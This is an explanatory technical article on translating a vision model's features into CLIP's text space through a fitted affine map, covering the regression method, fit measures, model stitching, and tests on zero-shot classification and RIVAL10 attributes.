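# Translating a vision model's features into text concepts through CLIP

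## Vision features, CLIP and concept vectors

Concept translation describes in words what a computer vision model has learned. A vision model turns each picture into a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, places pictures and sentences in one shared vector space. Mapping the vision model's numbers into that space makes them comparable with ordinary phrases. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei et al., 2023) found that a single linear layer does this mapping surprisingly well.

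*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet's labels name things rather than their locations, so the network wasn't trained to represent "in a tree". It might still register branches, since some animals appear among them far more often than others.

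The value of a vision feature doesn't show what the feature represents. The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 produces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 values at each position, and the network then averages over the 49 positions to get 2,048 values for the whole picture. If the 611th value is 0.83 for a photograph of a leopard on a branch, it could reflect bark, spots, dappled light, or some mixture that English has no word for.

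One could search the 2,048 values for one that rises whenever the picture contains a tree, and such searches sometimes succeed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work that found single units with a recognisable meaning and changed a model's behaviour by manipulating them, but also work in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task. The same information may also be present in many parts of the network. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) describes a test on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with photographs of pets. The experimenters gave 1,024 background pixels a deliberately weak warm or cool tint, then trained a linear classifier on each of four non-overlapping blocks of the network's hidden values to tell warm from cool. Each classifier got between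 56.1% and 60.9% of 442 held-out pictures right, where guessing gives about 50%. The margin over guessing is small, but the information was not confined to one block.

### The encoder and the head

Moayeri and colleagues split a classifier into two parts. The vision encoder, f, maps a picture x to a feature vector f(x), a list of d numbers. The classification head, g, maps the feature vector to a label. In ResNet-50, d is 2,048 and the head is one linear layer. For each class k the head holds 2,048 weights, w_k, and an offset, b_k, and computes a score, or logit:

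logit_k = w_k · f(x) + b_k

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities.

The prediction therefore depends on the picture only through these 2,048 numbers. Because the head computes only 1,000 weighted sums of them, the numbers can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. So the encoder can hold information that its head doesn't use, and "in a tree" could be information of that kind.

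### How CLIP puts pictures and sentences in one space

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each ending in a linear projection to a vector of the same length. Training makes the image and text vectors comparable, which their equal length alone would not do.

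Each training step takes 32,768 picture-text pairs and computes the similarity of every picture in the batch with every text, over a billion combinations. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the mismatched ones. The loss averages two cross-entropy losses, one for picking each picture's caption out of the 32,768 and one for picking each caption's picture. Before settling on matching, Radford and colleagues trained a language model to predict the words of the caption, but it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a much simpler word-predicting baseline. Switching that baseline from predicting words to matching pairs made it another four times more efficient. After training by matching, picture and text embeddings still lie on two separate cones of the space, according to work that *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations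 for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) builds on.

The similarity in question is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. For example, in two dimensions, suppose a picture has the embedding (3, 4), the phrase "in a tree" has (4, 3) and the phrase "indoors" has (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. The picture's similarity to "in a tree" is (3·4 + 4·3) / 25 = 0.96, and its similarity to "indoors" is (3·5 + 4·0) / 25 = 0.6. Doubling the picture's embedding to (6, 8) changes neither result, because similarity depends only on direction. Vectors at a right angle have similarity 0, and opposite vectors have similarity −1.

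CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the phrase with the highest score. In zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled examples of the classes, the text encoder embeds each class name, and CLIP predicts the class whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. The text embeddings serve the same function as the weights w_k in ResNet-50, except that anyone can produce a new one by typing a phrase. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's labelled training pictures. To produce probabilities, CLIP multiplies the cosine similarities by a learned scale, capped at 100, and applies softmax. At that cap, a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so small differences in angle can change the probabilities considerably.

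CLIP is no longer the strongest model of its type. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how SigLIP replaced the multiple-choice loss with a separate yes-or-no loss on each image-text pair, and how SigLIP 2 added self-distillation and masked prediction to the training. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares such encoders by connecting them to a language model. With the same language model and image resolution, a SigLIP 2 encoder averaged 53.12 over eleven benchmarks and OpenAI's CLIP averaged 49.76. In principle, either could supply the shared space for translation.

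The wording of the phrase matters more than one might expect. ImageNet contains construction cranes and cranes that fly, and the bare word "crane" does not separate them. Single words are also rare as captions in CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues found that putting the class name into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and that averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. They averaged the embeddings, not the resulting probabilities, so the finished classifier costs no more to run than one with a single template. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) writes the procedure out for a class c, K templates τ and a text encoder E_text:

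p_c = norm( (1/K) Σ_k E_text(τ_k(c)) )

"Norm" rescales the average to length one. If two templates gave (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the average would be (0.7, 0.7) and the rescaled vector about (0.71, 0.71). The accuracy gain from averaging varies with the model. For the CLIP version ViT-B/16, *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025) reports 66.92% accuracy on ImageNet with one template and 68.57% with 80, about half the improvement Radford and colleagues reported. On SigLIP 2, averaging still beat every individual template in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025).

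### Concept vectors from example pictures and from phrases

The idea that a direction in feature space can represent a concept predates CLIP. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed the concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find the vector for "striped", an analyst runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

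Kim and colleagues used it to ask how much a prediction responds to the concept. If z is the layer's output for one picture, the sensitivity of class k is the rate at which the logit changes as z moves along v:

S_k(x) = ∇logit_k(z) · v

Their summary score for "striped" and "zebra" is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. A random direction would give a score of 0.5. The head that follows ResNet-50's feature vector is linear, so the gradient there is w_k and S is the dot product w_k · v, which is the same for every picture. At earlier layers, S differs from picture to picture.

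The method needs examples for every concept, though sometimes only a few. With 30 pictures per concept from an image search, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This fits earlier observations that networks' images of dumbbells include an attached arm. But any set of pictures yields a vector, even a random set whose vector is meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, this test ruled out "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

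Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyzed how unstable the vectors are. The widely used Broden dataset has about 50 examples per concept on average, and an analyst who contrasts them with different random pictures in each run may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The summary score can still be unstable, because it counts only the sign of S, which flips easily when S is near zero. They also cite studies in which the vector for the same concept changed with the layer and with the set of example pictures.

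CLIP's text encoder can produce a concept vector without any examples. Moayeri and colleagues made their vectors by the averaging described above, using seven templates. For "in a tree", which is a setting rather than an object, they filled each template with each ImageNet class name, appended "in a tree", and averaged the resulting embeddings. That would be 7,000 embeddings if they used all 1,000 names, but encoding thousands of short phrases takes only seconds. Using "object" instead of the class names gave similar results.

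A concept activation vector lies in the feature space of the network under study, but the average of CLIP text embeddings lies in CLIP space and cannot by itself be used to probe ResNet-50. Concept translation therefore maps the model's features into CLIP space, so that any phrase can be used to probe the model. This map, called the aligner, is fitted once on images passed through both encoders. After that, adding a new concept takes only one sentence of text.

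Moayeri and colleagues tested the phrase "in a tree" on a ResNet trained with DINO, a self-supervised method that uses no labels. They mapped its features for ImageNet pictures into CLIP space and ranked the classes by average similarity to the phrase. The top-ranked classes do often appear in trees, but the ranking could come from recognising the species. Comparing pictures within a class is stronger evidence because the species is constant. There too, the highest-scoring pictures showed the animal in a tree and the lowest-scoring ones did not. However, this was a check by eye on selected pictures rather than a measurement.

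A concept may not have one fixed direction. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* measured how ResNet-18's final features changed when one texture replaced another in 1,024 bird photographs. The average direction of change was specific to the pair of textures, but it accounted for only 1.52% of the response in held-out pictures. A concept vector may therefore be correct on average but miss most of the change in any one picture.

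### What the image shows, what the features encode, what the prediction depends on

If ResNet-50's translated features for a photograph score high on "in a tree", that does not by itself show that the tree caused the network's label. Drawing that conclusion treats three separate questions as one.

What the image shows is a question about the picture, and CLIP can attempt it without ResNet-50. One compares CLIP's own image embedding with the phrase. What the features encode is a question about ResNet-50, and there one compares the mapped features with the same phrase. *CE-FAM* (2025), which describes a method for explaining classifiers, sets the two scores side by side:

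score from CLIP = E_image(x) · E_text(t)

score from the classifier = h(z) · E_text(t)

E_image and E_text are CLIP's encoders, t is the phrase, z holds the classifier's features and h is the learned map. Both lines use the same phrase and picture, but only the second score involves the classifier.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines a representation as encoding a property if the two share any information. The property is decodable if some readout from a stated family recovers it to within a stated error. Affine maps into CLIP space are one such family, so a low score may mean that the information is missing, or that it is present but no affine map can extract it. Researchers still have a reason to favour simple readouts. *Use and usability* (2026) explains that they often stand in for what the next layer could pick up, on the assumption that this layer can do linear but not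 nonlinear decoding. The assumption is safe for ResNet-50's feature vector because the next layer is the linear head.

Whether a prediction depends on a property is a causal question. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* says that a classifier uses a property if intervening on that property changes the distribution of its outputs, and proves that a property can be perfectly decodable yet unused. For example, a readout can detect a tree that lies along one of ResNet-50's 1,048 spare directions, but removing the tree from the features would not change any logit.

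This happens in trained networks too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines how vision transformers count objects. These models cut a picture into patches and represent each patch with a vector. In the final layers, a linear readout recovered the count from the vectors of the object patches, but those vectors had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the vectors of the same patches held only weak traces of the count, yet swapping them could change the answer.

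Kim and colleagues built a case in which all three questions have separate answers. They trained networks to tell zebras, cabs and cucumbers apart, using pictures with a word written in them. In one version the word was always correct, so every picture of a cab also contained the word "cab", and a description of the image would mention both. To find out what the networks relied on, they removed the words and measured the accuracy again. For cabs, the networks had relied more on the picture than on the word, however reliable the word had been in training. For cucumbers, some had relied on the word. Neither a description of the image nor a readout that found the word in the features could have predicted that difference.

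More generally, Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which one removes or changes information inside the model and checks whether what comes after it changes as expected. Another option is to translate only some of the features. The TEXTER method, from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), isolates the features that matter for the predicted class, then maps them into CLIP space.

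## Fitting an affine map from a vision model to CLIP

Moayeri and colleagues fit the aligner by regression. They pass the ImageNet training pictures through the vision model and CLIP's image encoder, then find the matrix and offset that best predict each picture's CLIP vector from its vision-model vector. This requires no captions or class labels, because the regression target is CLIP's embedding of the picture. Both encoders stay fixed.

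### The regression step by step

Let f_s be the source encoder, such as ResNet-50 without its head, and f_t the target encoder, here the image encoder of the CLIP version ViT-B/16. The aligner h takes a source feature vector z and computes

h(z) = Wᵀz + b

ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and CLIP ViT-B/16 embeds pictures in 512 dimensions, so W is a 2,048 × 512 matrix and b has 512 entries. That makes about 1.05 million numbers to fit, which is small next to the roughly 25 million parameters of a typical source model and the 80 million of the CLIP model. The best W and b minimise the average squared distance between the predicted and the actual CLIP embedding over the N training pictures:

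(1/N) Σ_x ‖Wᵀf_s(x) + b − f_t(x)‖²

Suppose an encoder has only two features and turns a photograph into z = (1, 2). If Wᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (2, 0), and b is (0, 2), then Wᵀz is (1 + 2, 2 + 0) = (3, 2), and adding b gives (3, 4). If CLIP's embedding of the photograph is also (3, 4), the photograph adds nothing to the loss.

Each coordinate of CLIP's embedding has its own column in W, so the problem splits into 512 separate linear regressions, each with 2,048 weights and an intercept. These have an exact solution, which Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, write as A⁺B. Each row of A holds the source features of one picture, each row of B holds its target features, and A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. A column of ones in A accounts for the intercept. Moayeri and colleagues instead used stochastic gradient descent, with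 a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and a small penalty on large weights. The fit converged within around six passes through the training pictures (epochs).

Before training, they rescale the features so that the variance of their entries is 4.5. They call this step crucial because some encoders produce features with very low variance, and limited numerical precision then makes the fit inaccurate. Rescaling also matters under gradient descent because tiny features produce tiny gradients and need large weights, which the penalty discourages. It would make no difference to an exact least-squares solution, since W would scale to compensate.

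Scale matters again when using the finished aligner. Because b is fixed, doubling z does not double h(z) and can change its direction. Moayeri and colleagues encountered this problem when they mapped the weight vectors of a classification head, instead of image features, into CLIP space. Head weights can be much longer or shorter than the feature vectors used in training. Rescaling them to the same variance as the image features improved the results drastically, most of all for transformers.

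Once W and b are fixed, the mapped features can be compared with concept vectors. Moayeri and colleagues also tried fitting a map from CLIP to the vision model and sending the text embedding through it, but found this less effective.

The method allows only affine maps because a more flexible map could change the meaning of the features. Suppose ResNet-50 had one feature for spotted fur and another for green surroundings. A deep network used as the aligner could learn that the two together usually mean a leopard in a tree, and the resulting description would then partly reflect what the aligner had learned. An affine map can only take weighted sums of the features and add constants.

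An affine map still has a good deal of freedom. W can greatly amplify a faint direction, and it can use directions that the classifier's own head ignores. Moayeri and colleagues write that "alignment minimally changes the content" of a representation. This is true of the map's form, but the map can change the relative prominence of different directions in the representation a lot.

### R² and retained accuracy

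The first measure of fit is R², the coefficient of determination, which gives the share of the variance in the target embeddings that the aligner predicts on held-out pictures:

R² = 1 − Σ_x ‖h(f_s(x)) − f_t(x)‖² / Σ_x ‖f_t(x) − m‖²

Here m is the mean target embedding. An aligner that returned m for every picture would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if a single CLIP coordinate has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four pictures, the mean is 4 and the squared deviations from it add up to 20. If the aligner predicts 2, 2, 6 and 6, each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4 and R² is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

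R² depends on the distance between the predicted and correct embeddings, but the comparison with phrases depends only on the predicted embedding's direction. If CLIP's embedding is (3, 4), a prediction of (6, 8) has a squared error of 25 but exactly the right direction. A prediction of (4, 3) has a squared error of only 2, but its direction is slightly off, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the correct embedding. So the similarity scores can be more accurate than a low R² suggests, or less accurate than a fairly high R² suggests.

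Least squares also pulls predictions towards the mean. When the least-squares problem is solved exactly, the variance of the predictions on the training pictures equals R² times the variance of the targets. At an R² of 0.6, the mapped features have 60% of the variance of CLIP's own embeddings, so a similarity threshold chosen on CLIP's embeddings may be wrong for them. Moayeri and colleagues avoid this problem in their image search by counting a concept as present if a picture's similarity to it is a chosen number of standard deviations above the average for that concept. They compute that average from the mapped features.

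The second measure, retained accuracy, tests whether the target model's classification head still works on the mapped features. If g_t is that head and y the correct label, then

aligned accuracy = share of test pictures with g_t(h(f_s(x))) = y

retained accuracy = aligned accuracy / share of test pictures with g_t(f_t(x)) = y

If the target model classifies 76% of the test images correctly with its own features and 57% with the mapped features, retained accuracy is 57/76 = 0.75. For a CLIP target, the text embeddings of the class names can serve as the classification head.

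Retained accuracy exceeded 1 for supervised vision transformers. When their features were mapped into another model's space, that model's head classified more pictures correctly than it did with its own features. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the transformers' richer features. The result also shows that high retained accuracy does not necessarily mean a faithful copy, because a perfect copy of the target's features would reproduce the target's mistakes and score exactly 1.

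### Which models map well onto which

Moayeri and colleagues compared 27 encoders in six groups and fitted maps between them in both directions. All the encoders except the CLIP models were trained only on ImageNet.

| Group | Encoders |
|---|---|
| Supervised ResNets | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 |
| Robust ResNets | Three ResNet-50s hardened against adversarial changes of different sizes |
| Supervised vision transformers | Swin, DeiT and ConViT, each in a small and a tiny version |
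| Self-supervised ResNets | MoCo, DINO, and SimCLR in two widths |
| Self-supervised vision transformers | MoCo in two sizes, DINO with two patch sizes |
| CLIP | Four models trained on OpenAI's data, two on YFCC, two on LAION |

R² was above 0.6 in many cases, and higher still between models that share an architecture or a training procedure. The ImageNet models also mapped well onto CLIP, even though CLIP was trained on different images and on captions. But an R² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, and R² doesn't show which concepts are in that part. It could be noise or everything CLIP encodes about written text in an image.

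Maps from CLIP to the other models did worse, with low retained accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this mainly to CLIP's relatively short embeddings, since regression is harder with fewer variables to predict from. The geometry partly supports this explanation. An affine map from 512 dimensions into ResNet-50's 2,048 can only reach a 512-dimensional slice of the larger space, so it loses any variation outside that slice.

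But Moayeri and colleagues also write that features are highly redundant, so the effective dimension of these spaces is low. If so, 512 inputs might be plenty. The CLIP models differ from the rest in training data, objective and dimensions, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes. The distinctions between the 1,000 ImageNet classes may matter less for CLIP's training objective than for that of a network trained only on those classes. Csiszárik and colleagues offer some independent evidence that size matters. They found that widening a small ResNet made its features easier to map onto those of a second copy, though they widened both networks together.

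### How much data the map needs

A random fifth of ImageNet's training pictures, about 256,000, was roughly enough to reach the target model's accuracy. This is unsurprising because with 2,048 source features, each target coordinate has 2,049 unknowns, which leaves about 125 pictures per unknown.

Moayeri and colleagues also trained the aligner on pictures from a random subset of the classes, and about a third of the classes was enough. A map fitted on some kinds of object can therefore work on kinds it was never fitted to. However, a random third of ImageNet contains close relatives of most of the remaining classes. ImageNet has well over a hundred dog breeds, for example, so a random third of its classes would include dozens of them. The result is therefore little evidence that the map would work on X-rays or satellite pictures. The target in both experiments was a self-supervised ResNet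 trained with SimCLR, so the fractions for a CLIP target could be somewhat different.

### Matching principal components

An affine map can mix the source features freely, so it can fit well even if the two spaces are not organised alike. To test whether they are, Moayeri and colleagues repeated the regression on principal components. The first component is the direction along which a model's features vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. They centred each model's features, kept the top 40 components and fitted a 40 × 40 matrix from one model's components to the other's.

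If the first component of one model corresponds to the first of the other, the second to the second, and so forth, the large entries of this matrix lie on its diagonal. Moayeri and colleagues rescaled each row of Wᵀ to length one and added up the squared entries within five places of the diagonal:

diag_i = Σ_j (Wᵀ_ij)², for all j with |i − j| ≤ 5

A value of 1 means that target component i depends only on source components of about the same rank. If the weights were spread evenly over all 40 source components, a middle row would score 11/40 (0.275) and the first row would score 6/40 (0.15).

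The matrix was almost diagonal among four CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data, two ResNets and two transformers. Components also matched closely among the supervised ResNets and among the self-supervised ResNets, with leading components generally matching better than later ones. They did not match closely among the supervised vision transformers, but those models' features still worked very well with other models' heads, so a useful affine map evidently does not require a one-to-one match.

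These scores compare only models within the same group. They are good evidence that two ResNets, or two CLIP models, arrange their most variable features in nearly the same order, but they do not measure how well ResNet-50's components line up with CLIP's.

The leading components may also not be the most important ones. Csiszárik and colleagues joined two copies of a small convolutional network through a bottleneck of 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. The combined network classified less accurately with a bottleneck chosen to preserve as much variance as possible than with one of the same size trained for the classification task. Some low-variance directions therefore mattered more for the task than some high-variance ones. R² has the same weakness, because an aligner raises it most by predicting whatever varies most in CLIP space.

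### Training the aligner on class labels

Instead of predicting CLIP's image embeddings, one can train the aligner to classify. Let t_k be the CLIP text embedding of the name of class k. The score of class k is then

s_k(x) = cos(Wᵀf_s(x) + b, t_k)

and training chooses W and b to minimise the cross-entropy between these scores and the correct labels. The text embeddings stay fixed. CLIP's image encoder is no longer needed, but every training picture needs a label.

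Moayeri and colleagues compared the two objectives on two ResNet-50s and two vision transformers, using zero-shot accuracy as their main quantitative test of the translation. They trained the other objective's aligner on ImageNet's labels. Regression was 4.99 points worse on average on tasks close to ImageNet, such as sorting its pictures into broader categories or recognising similar objects in other datasets. It was 11.21 points better on five unrelated tasks (hair colour, textures, plain colours, shapes and house numbers).

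Two photographs of leopards, one in a tree and one on open ground, have different CLIP embeddings but the same ImageNet label. The regression penalises an aligner that maps them to the same point. An aligner trained on labels can discard the difference without penalty, and may even benefit from doing so, because it only needs to put leopards near the word "leopard" and away from the other class names. It becomes more accurate on the classes but loses other information about the picture. This is a problem for concept translation, because the concepts of interest are mostly things other than the class name.

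The results differ by architecture, which the averages don't show. On the tasks close to ImageNet, regression lowered the ResNets' scores by only 1.50 points but the transformers' by 8.47. On the unrelated tasks, it raised them by 14.70 points for the ResNets and 7.72 for the transformers. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the transformers do worse because they have fewer features than CLIP has dimensions. The small version of DeiT, for example, has 384, so its mapped features cannot fill CLIP's 512-dimensional space. Separating the classes into clusters is less demanding, and 384 features may well be enough for it.

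The size of the 11-point advantage is somewhat uncertain. The colour task has only 11 pictures, one plain patch per colour, so a single patch changes an encoder's accuracy on that task by about nine points and, if the five tasks count equally, its average by nearly two. The direction of the result is more certain, since it holds for both architectures and has a clear explanation.

Csiszárik and colleagues had found a related conflict two years earlier. They started with the least-squares map between two networks and trained it further for the classification task, which lowered both the classification loss and R². R² was expected to fall because the least-squares map already had the best possible value on the data used to fit it. But the result means that the map with the best R² may not be the best one for classification. They write that least squares is "ignorant of the decision boundaries"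 in a network, meaning that it penalizes an error that pushes a picture across the boundary between two classes no more than an equally large error that leaves its class unchanged.

Neither objective uses the source model's decisions. The regression is fitted to CLIP's embedding of the picture, and the rival objective to the correct label, even when the source model gets that picture wrong. Moayeri and colleagues therefore mention, in the published version of their paper, a variant that replaces the labels with the source model's own predictions. This would be more faithful to the source model and need no labelled pictures.

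They also propose an approach without any pictures. If V is the weight matrix of the source model's head and T the matrix of class-name embeddings, one can look for a W that satisfies

T Wᵀ = V

so that mapping the features into CLIP space and comparing them with the class names reproduces the original logits, apart from the offsets and the length normalisation in cosine similarity. For ResNet-50, T is 1,000 × 512 and V is 1,000 × 2,048. The product on the left can have a rank of at most 512, while V can have a rank of up to 1,000, so in general only an approximate solution exists. Moayeri and colleagues left this idea to future work.

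### From model stitching to concept translation

Researchers were joining networks with linear maps well before CLIP existed. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the stitching layer in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They cut two networks in half and connected the lower half of the first to the upper half of the second through a trainable map E. If φ₁ is the lower half of the first network and φ₂′ the upper half of the second, training minimises the classification loss

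ℓ(y, φ₂′(E(φ₁(x))))

over labelled pictures. If the hybrid classifies about as well as the second network did on its own, the two lower halves provide interchangeable information, at least for this task. According to Csiszárik and colleagues, such hybrids, which they call "Franken-CNNs", often came close to the accuracy of the originals. In the early layers this could happen even when the first network had learned a different task.

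Concept translation replaces the upper half of the second network with CLIP's text embeddings. It also changes the purpose from finding out whether two networks are alike to naming what one of them represents. Moayeri and colleagues add that earlier stitching studies typically joined models of the same architecture. One exception is *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal et al., 2021), which Csiszárik and colleagues say joined very different architectures, such as a transformer and a residual network.

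Csiszárik and colleagues tested both ways of fitting the map, which they call direct matching (least squares on the features) and task loss matching (training on the final output). They joined networks that had the same architecture but different random starting weights, one layer at a time. On a 20-layer ResNet, task loss matching kept close to full accuracy and retained 80% even at its worst layer. Direct matching was clearly worse and failed completely at several layers, though it did fairly well at many others. Moayeri and colleagues' aligner uses direct matching, so its success at the final feature vector doesn't guarantee a good fit at an intermediate layer. Later work has extended the alignment to the separate contributions of a model's components.

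Success in stitching can also be hard to interpret. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports high accuracy for hybrids that feed a layer of one network into much earlier layers of another. The experimenters had expected a layer to be interchangeable with its near neighbours at most, because networks are thought to lose fine detail from layer to layer. One explanation they consider is that some networks keep most of that detail. In concept translation, it is also difficult to tell whether a well-fitted map proves that two models share the same content.

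Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022, do not need a fitted map. They describe each input by its position relative to a set of anchor points. Two models with entirely different coordinates may still both place a picture close to one anchor and far from another. Moayeri and colleagues cite this work as support for their claim that the spaces of different models are similar enough for a linear map. They also distinguish their method from knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a stronger one. Their method leaves the vision encoder unchanged.

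The aligner was still in use, unchanged, at the end of 2025. TEXTER, the method of *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, keeps the affine map, the squared-error loss and CLIP ViT-B/16 as the target, and trains the aligner on 20% of ImageNet's training pictures. For encoders whose aligner Moayeri and colleagues had released, it loads their weights. TEXTER differs in its input. It generates a synthetic picture that strongly activates the features behind a prediction, and sends that picture's features through the aligner instead of the photograph's. The aligner was trained only on photographs, so its R² on them may overstate how well it maps synthetic pictures.

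## Testing translated features against named concepts

R² and retained accuracy compare mapped features with another model's features, but they don't measure whether a phrase such as "in a tree" matches the right pictures. Moayeri and colleagues tested this in several ways, including sorting pictures by category name and turning a classifier's weights into words.

### Zero-shot classification

The main test was zero-shot classification using a vision model's mapped features in place of CLIP's own image embeddings. The vision models were trained only on ImageNet, which is about 0.3% of the size of CLIP's training set. CLIP's performance on the same tests served as a rough upper limit.

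Some tasks involved sorting ImageNet's pictures into broader groups, such as salamanders, turtles and lizards. On a task with 17 groups, self-supervised vision transformers, which were trained without category labels, reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. The models also did well on pictures from other datasets, and in a few cases they beat CLIP.

The aligner, however, was trained to match CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet's training pictures, which included the salamanders. Because the aligner is affine, the 85% score is good evidence that a linear readout can separate the 17 groups. But CLIP determined which directions count as "salamander", and the score doesn't show that the encoder represents salamanders as a group. A stricter test would fit the aligner without any salamander pictures.

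On handwritten digits and house numbers, most models did only slightly better than guessing. An adversarially trained ResNet did about twice as well as the others on handwritten digits, for no obvious reason, but still far worse than CLIP, which also did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned what distinguishes one digit from another, since digits are of little use for classifying ImageNet images.

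The translation step could also explain the failure on digits. Digits are rare in the pictures used to fit the aligner, so losing them would add little to the regression's error, and CLIP's embedding of "a photo of the digit seven" may be a poor target. One could test this by training a linear classifier on the original features with labelled digits. If it succeeded, the fault would lie in the translation rather than the encoder.

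Most models beat CLIP at naming colours, which Moayeri and colleagues take as a sign that CLIP may be relatively insensitive to colour. However, the test set was the 11 plain patches, so a large lead may come from only one or two of them. The lead is also odd, since a perfect aligner would only tie with CLIP. A photograph of a blue truck, unlike a plain patch, also contains many things besides colour that could affect the score.

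### Attribute prediction on RIVAL10

Translated features can be tested on real photographs with RIVAL10, a dataset that Moayeri, Pope and colleagues introduced in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022). It contains about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Paid annotators marked which of 18 attributes, such as wheels, wings, horns or text, each picture shows and outlined where each one appears. None of the 18 is a plain colour, but the 2023 paper reports 28 attributes, including colours.

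Moayeri and colleagues mapped the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 into CLIP space and used the similarity to each attribute's concept vector as a score for that attribute. They evaluated these scores by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random picture with the attribute scores higher than a random picture without it. For example, if two pictures with wheels score 0.30 and 0.22, and two without score 0.25 and 0.18, the picture with wheels scores higher in three of the four possible pairings. The AUROC is then 0.75, compared with an average of 0.5 for guessing.

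The translated features scored 0.8 overall, and at least 0.75 on 72% of the attributes. Scores were highest for parts of objects, where they were nearly perfect, and lowest for colours.

A high AUROC doesn't show that the score responds to the attribute itself, because many attributes are correlated with particular classes. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), which uses RIVAL10 for formal checks on a classifier, finds that the labels "wheels", "tall", "long", "rectangular", "metallic" and "text" each apply to more than 70% of the training images of trucks. A score that only tracked whether an image shows a car or truck would therefore have a very high AUROC for "wheels". Colours vary more within a class, so recognising the class helps less, which could explain why colours had lower AUROCs. A better test of "wheels" would use only images of trucks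 and compare those with visible wheels to those without.

The labels also contain errors. On pictures with known answers, the annotators' first-round precision averaged 0.81 and their recall 0.84, so about one in five of the attributes they marked was wrong and they missed about one in six. A second round removed false positives but did not add the attributes they had missed. Even a score that tracked an attribute perfectly might therefore have an AUROC below 1.

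### A concept bottleneck without concept labels

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes their three ways of training the concept predictor and the classifier: independently, with the classifier learning from the true concept labels; in sequence, with the classifier learning from predicted concepts; or both at once. All three need concept labels, which are expensive.

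Moayeri and colleagues replaced the concept predictions with the 28 similarity scores and trained one linear layer to predict the ten classes from them. They used attribute labels only to check the scores. The classifier was 93.8% accurate. A linear classifier given the true attribute labels reached 94.5%, so the translated scores appear to be almost as useful as the real attributes.

Because the last layer is linear, one can calculate how much each concept adds to a class. If c_i is the score for concept i and w_i its weight for the class, its "logit share" is

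share_i = w_i c_i / Σ_j |w_j c_j|

In one example, the bottleneck labelled a truck as a ship. "Blue" had a larger share of the ship logit than of the truck logit, and the gap was wider than for any other concept. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned to associate blue with ships because of water and sky, and that the blue sky above the truck caused the error.

The calculation is easy to follow with three concepts and invented numbers:

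| Concept | Score | Weight for ship | Share for ship | Weight for truck | Share for truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.3 | 6 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Wheels | 0.2 | −3 | −0.21 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Wet | 0.1 | 4 | 0.14 | −1 | −0.06 |

The ship logit is 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6 and the truck logit is 0.3 + 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.4, so "ship" wins. If the score for "blue" were 0.2, the logits would be 1.0 and 1.3, and "truck" would win.

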